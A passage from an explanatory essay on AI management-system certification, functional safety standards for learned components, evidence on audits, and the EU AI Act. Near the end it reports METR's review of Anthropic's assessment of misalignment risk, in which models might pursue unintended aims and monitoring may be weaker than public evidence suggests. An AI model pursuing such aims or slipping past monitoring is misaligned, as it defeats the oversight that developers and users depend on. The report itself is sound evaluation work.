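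Besides having the right documents, a company has to verify that its risk treatments are effective, monitor its controls and act when they fail. But the standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so the company's performance is judged against its own plan.

The reply to this criticism is that AI systems change. According to Annex B, a system's performance can shift when the data it receives changes, even if the system does not keep learning during use. If the screening company releases an update every month, a laboratory's test of the January version reveals little about the December one. A procedure that tests every release covers all 12, and the series of results lets the company notice a gap growing from two points to four and then six. The company with no records has the better software today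 but might not notice if it got worse.

This is a good argument for a repeatable process, and I expect most critics would accept it. It does not show that a process is enough, because a company can apply the same lax limit every month. A buyer who cares about applicants would want the systems tested against an outside limit and the process behind them audited. The EU commissioned other standards for its AI Act partly because ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates individual systems. However, iTeh Standards lists ISO/IEC 42001 as having been a European standard since 2026.

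If an employer's contract with the screening company allows a gap of at most five points, the company has to take that limit into account when it sets its objectives, and an auditor can check whether it did. Without an outside limit like this, the standard still requires the company to have risk criteria, a designated manager to accept the remaining risk, and somebody to look at the effects on applicants, but it does not specify which groups to compare, how large a gap to allow, how long to keep the results of an impact assessment or whether applicants may read them.

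Clause 6.1.2 gives auditors one way to question a company's choices. It requires a risk assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. If the company's test relies on grades from recruiters who mark down career breaks, an auditor could argue that the results are consistent and comparable but not valid. To do so, the auditor would need to understand fairness testing, have time to examine the data, and be willing to disappoint the client paying for the audit.

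## 2024 to 2026: Functional safety of products that contain AI

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no numerical limits, but engineers who build machines that can injure people have worked with such limits for decades. Their basic standard is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in all industries. It deals with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. One example is a sensor that switches a robot off when somebody opens the gate in the fence around it. The fence also protects people, but it is not functional safety because it involves no control system.

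### Safety functions and integrity levels

The manufacturer of a robot that carries goods around a warehouse begins with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the robot could hurt someone and estimates how severe and how likely each one is. For example, the robot could drive into a worker. The manufacturer should first try to reduce this danger through design, perhaps by building a lighter robot, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings to users. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), an introductory guide, also gives priority to safer design.

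If too much risk remains, the manufacturer specifies a safety function, such as stopping the robot before it touches a person in its path. It also specifies how reliably the function has to work, using one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). The more the hazard analysis depends on the function to reduce the risk, the higher the level.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use | Average time between failures in non-stop operation | Chance of failure each time, for functions needed at most once a year |
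|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The manufacturer uses its own judgement in the hazard analysis, but once it settles on SIL 2, a table sets the limit on its failure rate. The company that sells applicant-screening software has no such table, so it sets its own limit.

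According to IEC (2022), safety integrity covers both random hardware failures and systematic failures, such as those in software. Engineers can estimate hardware failure rates from records of past failures. Software does not wear out, but it can fail because of mistakes in specification or design. IEC 61508 therefore recommends software development methods for each safety integrity level (SIL), such as tracing every requirement to the code and back. Developers do not have to run conventional safety software for a thousand years to show that it meets SIL 3.

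### Why learned components fit badly

For a long time, the standards offered little to manufacturers that wanted a neural network to decide when their product should stop. *AI at work* (2021) found that ISO/IEC TR 24028, the report on trustworthiness, only referred readers to classic safety functions such as light barriers. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) concluded from a row in the software tables of IEC 61508 that the standard does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above. But the row is headed "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it arguably covers only software that uses AI to correct faults.

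ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, addresses the functional safety of products that contain AI and explains why the usual software methods work poorly on learned components. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report unchanged.

One reason is that a learned component has no complete specification. Even with a seemingly clear requirement such as "detect every person", the network's behaviour depends on the pictures used to train it. Somebody has to decide whether enough of them show people in wheelchairs, and no line in the finished network corresponds to "wheelchair".

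Reviewers can check the software libraries that run a neural network, but they cannot read its logic from millions of learned parameters. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run does not help much, because neural networks typically have no branching statements, so processing a single picture may run almost all of the code.

Finally, the network's behaviour depends on data, and the effects of different data are hard to separate. Engineers can usually test each protective measure in conventional software separately, but adding pictures of crouching workers to a network's training set may make it worse at recognising workers behind shelves. The network's performance can also decline after release because the lighting changes or the warehouse installs a new type of camera.

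### Thirty million hours without a failure

A manufacturer that cannot rely on these methods could try to prove reliability by testing. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). To find the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate, set this probability to 5 per cent:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

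At any higher rate, a test of that length would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing without a failure.

SIL 3 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, so the test would have to run for about 30 million hours without a failure. That would take about 3,400 years with one robot, or 3.4 years with 1,000 robots running day and night. One failure would raise the total to about 47 million hours. Even the SIL 1 limit would require 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years with one robot.

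The calculation also assumes, generously, that the failure rate stays constant, that one failure doesn't make another more likely, and that somebody notices every failure. The test conditions have to resemble real use, which the technical report calls a key assumption. The robot must also stay the same, so in principle every retraining of the network restarts the count, and a company that updates its robots monthly would never finish.

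### Usage levels and technology classes

The technical report gives an example scheme for deciding which existing methods apply. The first step is to identify what the AI does. The robot examples in this table are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | A network decides when to stop for a person |
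| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network reports that a camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An AI tool writes code for the stop function |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect on it | A route planner avoids busy aisles, so the robot has to stop less often |
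| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | A network reads parcel labels |

The scheme then sorts AI technology by how well existing methods work on it. Developers can build and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but additional methods can fill the gap. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient.

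Existing methods are sufficient for Class I technology at every level and for every class at level D. At levels A1 to C, Class II technology needs additional requirements in areas such as data, testing and system design, while Class III technology has no known route to sufficient safety. The scheme allows only level D components to keep learning during use.

The boundary between Classes II and III is the most important and the hardest to draw. In its robot example, the technical report puts the network in Class II because it can list methods for each property the network should have. The list includes performance indicators for images and criteria for when to stop testing, but gives no values for either. A sceptical assessor could decide from the same list that the methods are not enough and put the network in Class III.

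The usage level can also be debatable. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes AI that helps operators understand a hydrogen leak, while an independent conventional system handles emergency shutdown. The paper assigns the AI to level D. But if operators act on the AI's predictions, the shutdown system may have to step in more or less often. The technical report gives such a change as an example of level C.

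### Putting limits on a learned component

According to the technical report, designing a system to tolerate failures is preferable to relying only on better AI. One such design adds a conventional supervisor that keeps the learned component's commands within safe limits.

Suppose a learned controller chooses the robot's speed, and the robot takes a quarter of a second to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. At 2 metres per second it needs 1.5 metres to stop, but at 1 metre per second it needs only half a metre. If a distance sensor shows one clear metre ahead, the supervisor can limit the speed to 1.5 metres per second, whatever the controller requests. An assessor then has to understand the supervisor, the sensor and the brakes, but not the controller.

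If the limits are too tight, the robot follows the supervisor and gains nothing from the learned controller. The design also fails if only a neural network can recognise the danger, because the supervisor then depends on the kind of component it is meant to control.

A second design uses a monitor that checks for unusual inputs or outputs and, when it detects one, switches to a simpler back-up controller or cuts the power. The monitor cannot safely rely on the network's own confidence scores, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output.

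A third combines the outputs of several networks by voting. If two networks each miss one person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. If the second network also misses a tenth of the people the first one misses, this rises to once in 10,000. Using different teams, training data and hardware can reduce this overlap, but the manufacturer still has to show that the overlap has been reduced.

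### A robot that stops for people

In the technical report's warehouse example, cameras send pictures to a neural network, which estimates how far away everything is. Conventional software turns these estimates into a three-dimensional view and signals the motor to stop if anything is too close. The network is at level A1 and in Class II, while existing standards cover the rest of the chain.

The manufacturer starts with the test data, which needs pictures of every dangerous situation in the hazard analysis, with reasonable variations and enough examples of each. The results should also stay stable when a picture changes in ways that would not matter to a person. This check draws on the robustness methods that SC 42 has described elsewhere.

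Suppose the stop function needs SIL 2, and a person steps into the robot's path once every ten hours on average. The limit of one dangerous failure per million hours allows one missed person in 100,000 encounters. By the same 3/*n* rule, the manufacturer needs about 300,000 encounters without a miss. Staging them would be much quicker than driving for 3 million hours, most of which would pass with nobody in the way. Consecutive camera pictures are nearly identical, so the 300,000 pictures that a camera records in less than three hours at 30 a second count as far fewer than 300,000 tests.

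A second sensor could reduce the testing further. Suppose a conventional laser scanner stops the robot in 99 of every 100 cases that the network misses. The network can then miss one person in 1,000, which takes only 3,000 encounters to show. The cameras remain useful because many scanners see only a thin horizontal slice near the floor and may not detect someone leaning into the robot's path. The manufacturer would need evidence that the scanner stops the robot that often, especially when someone is leaning into its path.

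### From a report to requirements

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it cannot require a manufacturer to do any of this. SC 42 and the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508 are therefore working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI's proposal, *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, argued that gaps in the general functional safety standards made it hard for industries to adopt AI.

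Part 1 of the new technical specification will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. The comment period on Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* project page of Serbia's standards institute (ISS). ISO still listed all three parts as committee drafts in June 2026, so the wording could change considerably.

Requirements would let an assessor reject a safety case that skipped the classification or lacked suitable test data, but they might not define what counts as enough evidence for Class II. An assessor would need a rule for that, or at least worked examples with numbers.

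### Road vehicles

The car industry got its own document sooner, when ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in 2024. A publicly available specification (PAS) ranks below a full international standard but can contain requirements. The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 includes a clause on conformity (ISO, 2024).

ISO/PAS 8800 works alongside two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough, which is often how learned components fail. For example, a working camera system may not recognise a person in a wheelchair.

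*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating how much charge is left in a battery, describes how the documents fit together. Engineers first decide which parts of the system ISO 26262 can cover unchanged, then divide the vehicle's safety requirements among its components, including the AI system. If the AI system cannot meet its requirements, they may have to change those requirements or the design around it. For example, if a network cannot detect pedestrians reliably in heavy rain, engineers could lower the car's top speed or disable self-driving in those conditions.

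The requirements for the AI system also draw on the conditions in which it will operate and on weaknesses found during use. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) applies this approach to a component that detects whether an automated vehicle is inside its permitted area.

According to BSI, ISO/PAS 8800 was inspired by ISO/IEC TR 5469. It is more specific because it covers only road vehicles and builds on standards that carmakers already use. Its goal, at least in the committee draft summarised by Genorma, is a convincing argument for the "absence of unreasonable risk". That phrase sets no numerical limit, so engineers and assessors still have to agree on what is reasonable.

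### Discrimination and misuse

ISO/IEC TR 5469 uses the definition of harm from IEC 61508, which covers physical injury, damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment. Losing a job interview is not harm under this definition, so the screening software is outside the scope of TR 5469.

Adding discrimination to the definition would not alone make the method work. A robot's failure to stop is visible, but one rejected application usually does not show whether the software discriminates. To find out, somebody has to compare groups of applicants and choose a measure of fairness. The robot also has a safe state, because it can usually stand still without hurting anyone. The screening software has no obvious equivalent, because applicants are left waiting if it stops and all lose their chance if it rejects everybody.

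Misuse of a chatbot is a different problem, because no component malfunctions when the chatbot writes a persuasive letter for a fraudster. The 3/*n* calculation would not help, because it assumes that future conditions resemble the test. People who want to misuse a chatbot search for requests that the testers missed, and they share the ones that work. The technical report discusses inputs designed to fool a network in a safety system, but not how to control malicious action arising from cyber threats.

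The health part of the definition arguably includes a chatbot that makes somebody's mental illness worse. A conventional supervisor can measure the distance to a wall but has no comparable way to measure whether a reply will harm a particular reader.

Discrimination can still occur inside a safety function. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1 per cent of the people who cross the warehouse robot's path. The network misses one in 2,000 of them and nobody else. Overall, it misses one person in 200,000, which is well within the SIL 2 limit in the example, but wheelchair users bear all the risk. The manufacturer can prevent this by listing wheelchair users separately in the hazard analysis and requiring the network to meet the limit for them as well.

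## 2024 to 2026: Certification and the evidence on whether it works

Unlike an assessor of the warehouse robot, an auditor of the company that sells applicant-screening software has no published failure limit to apply and relies on documents, interviews and a sample of records. Certification bodies began selling these audits soon after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, and several of the largest AI companies now hold a certificate. Researchers have studied whether older certificates for quality, pollution and workplace safety improve results, but research on the AI certificate has barely begun.

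### How a company earns a certificate

Auditors follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which has general rules for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's national accreditation board, reproduces requirements from both.

The company applies to a certification body, proposes a scope and discloses whether a consultant helped it build its management system. If the body accepts, the process runs as follows.

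| Step | What happens | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Auditors study the design of the management system and judge whether the company is ready | Before stage 2, with time for the company to fix problems |
| Stage 2 | Auditors check whether the company follows its own policies and procedures | After a written stage 1 report |
| Decision | Somebody who did not carry out the audit grants or refuses the certificate | After a review of the findings |
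| Surveillance | Auditors return to look at changes, complaints, earlier findings and parts of the system | At least once a calendar year, the first time within 12 months |
| Recertification | Auditors examine the whole system again | In the third year, before the certificate expires |

In stage 1, the auditors would read the screening company's AI policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability, a document explaining which controls the company uses. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a certification body, describes a stage 1 visit that usually lasts two days and includes a discussion of the business with top management. In stage 2, the auditors might interview the head of product, watch a tester measure the career-break gap and ask for the test reports for some of the past year's releases.

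Auditors cannot read everything, so they work from a sample, and every audit report has to say so. Suppose the company made 12 releases in a year and skipped the test for one of them. An auditor who picks three releases at random has a 25 per cent chance of picking that one. If the company skipped the test for four releases, the chance of picking at least one of them is about 75 per cent. Sampling therefore detects repeated lapses better than single ones.

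A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. The certification body has to verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity before it can grant the certificate. If the body can't verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the body only has to accept the company's plan for correction. Four skipped tests out of 12 might well be a major nonconformity, but one would probably be minor, so the company could receive its certificate before fixing the cause.

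Companies agree the dates of ordinary audits in advance and can object to particular auditors. A certification body can also visit at short notice, for example to investigate a complaint. When it receives a complaint about a certified company, it must consider whether the management system works. A rejected applicant could therefore complain to the certification body even if the screening company had excluded the control that lets outsiders report problems. But the applicant would need to know that software had scored the application, which company made the software and who had certified that company.

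If a company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, the certification body suspends the certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the company still has not solved the problem, the body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 added

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which helps auditors apply ISO/IEC 42001, in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 itself. In the meantime, accreditation bodies assessed certification bodies against more general requirements, according to *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), a study by the consultancy Tesseract Academy. The American accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024. An early certificate still has some value, but a buyer has less reason to assume that the auditors knew much about AI.

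The new standard requires auditors to have, at a minimum, an education equivalent to university level, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and one year of work related to AI systems (ISO, 2025). They also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must know the main SC 42 documents on bias, risk and impact assessment, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system.

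One year of AI experience is not much for an auditor who may have to dispute a company's fairness test. The audit team can bring a technical expert, who advises the auditors but cannot act as one. Whoever makes the final decision may have only general knowledge, as long as a technically competent colleague has reviewed the audit report.

The company can tell the certification body that some material, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive to show. The certification body must then decide whether it can audit the system adequately without that material, and must refuse to go ahead if it cannot. For the screening company, the raw data would include real people's CVs and recruiters' grades. An auditor who sees only a summary can confirm that the test took place, but is unlikely to discover that the recruiters gave lower grades to applicants with career breaks.

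ISO/IEC 42006 also limits the company's freedom to choose a convenient scope. The certification body must ensure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The screening company therefore could not have its work on the software certified while leaving out the team that prepares the training data. But the rule probably does not require it to include a second, riskier product.

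Another provision requires auditors to determine whether the company has achieved the objectives of its management system. If one of the screening company's objectives is a gap of at most five points, the auditors must look at the actual gap as well as the procedure for measuring it.

The standard also sets rules for audit time. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by Sensiba, a firm that advises companies on these audits, lists the number of auditor days by the number of people whose work affects the AI management system. In its table, a producer is responsible for an AI product's whole life cycle. Selected rows follow.

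| People in scope | Producer | Developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

If the screening company has 40 such people and counts as a producer, it gets 8.5 auditor days, or 68 hours at eight hours a day. ISO/IEC 42001 has seven clauses of requirements and 38 controls. If all of them apply, the auditors have about an hour and a half for each, including time to write the report. That is enough to look for missing records and ask difficult questions about a few of the requirements and controls, but hardly enough to repeat a fairness test. Audit time also grows much more slowly than the number of people in scope, so a company with 150 gets only 2.6 times as many days as one with ten.

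### Who pays the auditor

A company seeking certification chooses the certification body and pays for the audit, so a strict body risks losing clients to a lenient one. In a statement about its accreditation in November 2025, BSI, which sells both standards and certification, described the AI certification market as increasingly crowded.

Several rules are meant to keep this payment from influencing the result. A certification body cannot sell consulting on management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 forbids it to advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also cannot carry out their internal audits, even if the service is called something else. During an audit, it may point out room for improvement but may not recommend a solution. It must also examine whether its sources of income threaten its impartiality.

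Accreditation adds a second layer of checks. The accreditation body reviews the certification body's procedures, and its staff can observe auditors at work. NABCB's checklist is a form for reviewing those procedures. A certification body that breaks the rules can lose the accreditation that many customers require. This gives auditors a reason to be careful, but the client still pays their employer, and certification bodies also pay the accreditation bodies that assess them.

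The best evidence that this arrangement matters comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and their factories reduced pollution.

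The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Gujarat's auditors also had weaker supervision than accredited certification bodies have, and a chimney reading is easier to recheck than a judgement about a risk assessment. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that professional rules alone can solve the problem. Neither ISO/IEC 17021-1 nor ISO/IEC 42006 requires random assignment of auditors or payment from a common fund.

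### The number of certificates and who holds them

ISO's annual survey of certificates first covered ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition, according to *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) by Global ACI, an international association of accreditation bodies. The survey counts only certificates that were valid on 31 December 2025 and came from accredited certification bodies.

Global ACI's announcement gives no separate figure for ISO/IEC 42001. The survey found about 3.28 million certificates in total, of which 2.95 million were for ISO 9001 on quality, ISO 14001 on the environment and ISO 45001 on workplace safety. That leaves about 330,000 for all other standards combined, including ISO/IEC 42001. Its share of these is probably small, because it has been available for only two of the survey's more than 30 years.

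ISO/IEC 42001 certification is already common among the largest AI companies. CEPA, an American think tank, calls the standard the first global trust mark for AI and lists Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders. It adds that AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained certification for parts of their AI operations. A buyer therefore has to check which operations a certificate covers, as well as which company holds it.

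AWS announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024. It covered four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Q Business, an assistant for office work; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. It did not cover Rekognition, Amazon's service for analysing images and faces. AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, ended with no findings, meaning the auditors recorded no nonconformities in what they examined. That result is not a measure of how accurate the services are, such as how often Transcribe gets words wrong.

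A certificate's scope can also cover a different activity from the one a buyer has in mind. The certificate of Auditdata (2026), a company in Copenhagen, covers its use of AI to support software development, operation and product improvement, and in consulting and internal processes. Customers would be wrong to read it as an assessment of AI features in the company's products. As ISO/IEC 42006 requires, the certificate also identifies the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and includes a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The term "trust mark" is therefore misleading, at least if customers expect to find the mark on a product.

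### What studies of older standards found

Suppose researchers tested many screening products and found an average career-break gap of four points at certified companies and eight points at the others. If the certified companies already had a gap of five points before they applied, and the others stayed at eight, certification can explain only one point of the four-point difference between the groups. The other three points are due to selection, because companies with fairer software were more likely to apply.

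An employer choosing between two suppliers may not care about the difference, since the certified one has the smaller gap either way. It matters a great deal to a legislature that wants to require or reward certification. Once every company must be certified, selection disappears and only the improvement that certification causes is left.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that had not. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business. Among the survivors, sales and employment grew by roughly a tenth more than at the matched companies, and average earnings also rose faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

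Matching removes differences that researchers can see, such as size and industry. It cannot fully rule out that a company wins a large customer, gets certified because that customer asks for it, and then grows because of the new orders. The benefits also went mainly to the companies and their employees. ISO 9001 is about quality, so the small change in injuries is not very surprising, but it is a reason not to expect a certificate to improve something the standard does not focus on.

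ISO 14001 is a closer parallel to the AI standard, because it deals with harm to outsiders and sets no emission limits. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash analysed over 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record, and modelled its decision to seek certification.

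This suggests that a standard for processes can change results, which is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001. However, all these facilities had to obey legal limits and could expect government inspections, so the management system may have worked partly because it helped them comply with rules that somebody else enforced. A screening company in a country with weak discrimination law would not face comparable pressure.

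An average can also hide large differences between certificate holders. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found that certified facilities that had implemented ISO 14001 well had better environmental performance than those that made little use of it in daily work. Auditors had given both groups the same certificate, so customers could not use it to tell them apart.

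The most direct attempt to separate the effect of certification from the tendency of safer workplaces to seek it concerns OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of ISO 45001. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel combined certification companies' records with official American data on workplace injuries. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to get certified, and that their injuries and illnesses then fell by about a fifth relative to comparable workplaces. The study was observational, so another change at the same time, such as a new safety manager, could explain part of the fall.

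Together, these studies make it reasonable to expect a modest benefit from a management standard that a company takes seriously, but they give much less support for trusting any particular certificate.

### Early evidence on ISO/IEC 42001

No comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001 seems to exist yet, partly because few companies had held a certificate for more than a year by the end of 2025. The lack of outcome data is a more serious obstacle. Researchers compared certified sites with others using the injury records that American workplaces have to keep and the pollution reports that large factories have to file, but screening companies do not have to publish how often their software overlooks qualified people.

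Researchers could avoid this problem by sending the same set of invented job applications through many screening products before and after some of the suppliers are certified. They would need the suppliers' cooperation or an employer's account, and enough suppliers to distinguish an effect from chance.

In an August 2026 study, the consultancy Tesseract Academy examined how much a buyer can verify about a certificate from public sources. It searched 9,278 records in the public register of UKAS, the British accreditation body, and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, although BSI had announced its UKAS accreditation for the standard nine months earlier. The international database of certificates was also of little help, because users cannot list certificates by the certification body that issued them.

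The study also examined the table that NIST published to link its AI risk framework to ISO/IEC 42001. The table's 281 references all lead to the standard's clauses or to the guidance in Annex B, and none leads to a control in Annex A, which companies have to use when they draw up a statement of applicability. But Annex B follows the numbering of Annex A, so a reader can usually find the matching control quickly.

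The study is useful but weak evidence on certification. An accreditation may exist even if a register does not list it, and the consultancy could not search the American or Dutch registers. The consultancy also sells checks of suppliers' AI claims, so it gains if buyers worry about them. Its advice is still sound. An employer should ask the screening company for the certificate number, the names of the certification and accreditation bodies, the date of accreditation, and the statement of applicability or at least a list of the excluded controls.

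### Certificates and technical reviews

Even a genuine certificate with a broad scope doesn't show how well the AI works. Somebody has to examine the system or the evidence about it to find that out. A technical reviewer of the screening software could run new applications through it, use independent experts' grades instead of the recruiters', and recalculate the gap. The reviewer might find a gap of nine points where the company had reported three, even if the auditor correctly reported that the company had tested every release and kept all its records.

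Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that concerns how the company manages its AI work. By contrast, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the evidence for one of Anthropic's conclusions about risk in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which its models pursue aims that nobody intended.

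METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

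These criticisms do not show that the certification auditors made a mistake, because a company can meet the standard's risk assessment requirements with evidence that a specialist finds unconvincing. Few auditors could dispute such evidence when researchers disagree about the risk, and the audit has to cover many other subjects in the same few days.

The technical review also has weaknesses. METR assessed one section of one report, which covered a single point in time, whereas certification auditors have to return every year. METR also had no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough, so another reviewer could have reached a different verdict. A customer would learn more from the surveillance audits about whether Anthropic keeps its procedures up to date, and more from METR's review about dangerous behaviour.

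### ISO/IEC 42007 and the assessment of AI systems

SC 42 is also preparing guidance on certifying AI systems themselves. In October 2024 it approved a joint working group with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). The group is writing ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for developing conformity assessment schemes. A scheme specifies what to assess, which requirements to use, who may do the assessment and how to check the product afterwards. The text had reached the enquiry stage by June 2026, according to ISO's list of projects.

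ISO/IEC 42007 will offer a "high-level framework and guidance", according to its title. It would therefore help someone design a certification scheme for screening software, but a laboratory could not certify the software against ISO/IEC 42007 itself. The scheme's owner, perhaps an industry association or a regulator, would still have to choose the requirements.

Such a scheme could use ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 allows for this, with the aim of avoiding duplicate tests. For example, a laboratory could test the screening software once a year with its own job applications and refuse a product certificate if the career-break gap exceeded five points. For the monthly releases in between, it could rely partly on the company's certified procedure for testing changes. The product could then carry a mark, which the management system certificate alone does not allow.

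This would cost more than a management system certificate alone. The laboratory would also need applications the company had never seen, because otherwise the company could adjust its software to pass. The scheme's owner would have to defend the five-point figure to companies, employers and applicants.

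## 2021 to 2026: The EU AI Act gives standards legal force

A company can ignore a certification scheme or an ISO standard unless a customer asks for it. The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, makes some standards harder to ignore. It requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to manage risks and check their data for bias, among other things. Companies that meet these requirements by following an officially approved European standard get a legal advantage.

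### Essential requirements and the presumption of conformity

The Act borrows this method from EU product law. Since 1985, product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards, the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

Toys are a simple example. The law requires the parts of a toy for children under three to be too big to swallow or inhale. The standard EN 71-1 describes a small test cylinder, and any part that fits inside it fails. A toymaker can do this test in seconds, and an inspector can repeat it.

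The Commission first asks one or more of three recognised bodies to write a standard. The three are CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. Once the text is adopted, the Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. A standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law is called a harmonised standard.

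Article 40 of the AI Act applies the presumption to high-risk AI systems, but only for the requirements that the standard covers. If the Official Journal cited a standard on bias in data but none on accuracy, the screening company could rely on that standard for its duty to look for bias in its training data, but it would have to show in some other way that the software is accurate enough.

An authority can rebut the presumption, for example by testing the software and finding bias that the company's checks missed, but it has to produce the evidence. A competitor that uses its own method has to convince the authority that the method satisfies the law, and may not find out whether it does until an inspection.

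For some products, following a standard also lets the company avoid an external assessment. Under Article 43, a company that sells facial recognition software may assess its own product if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, an independent body generally has to assess it. The screening company may assess itself whether or not it applies the standards, so it mainly gains legal certainty from following them.

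Article 41 lets the Commission write its own rules, called common specifications, which give the same presumption. It can do this only if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, and if the Official Journal cites no suitable standard and is unlikely to do so within a reasonable period. A company that does not follow a common specification has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent, so common specifications are closer to binding rules than harmonised standards are.

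### Two missed deadlines

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data quality and governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, took on the work. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline and then an extended one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

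| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The final Act appears in the Official Journal |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
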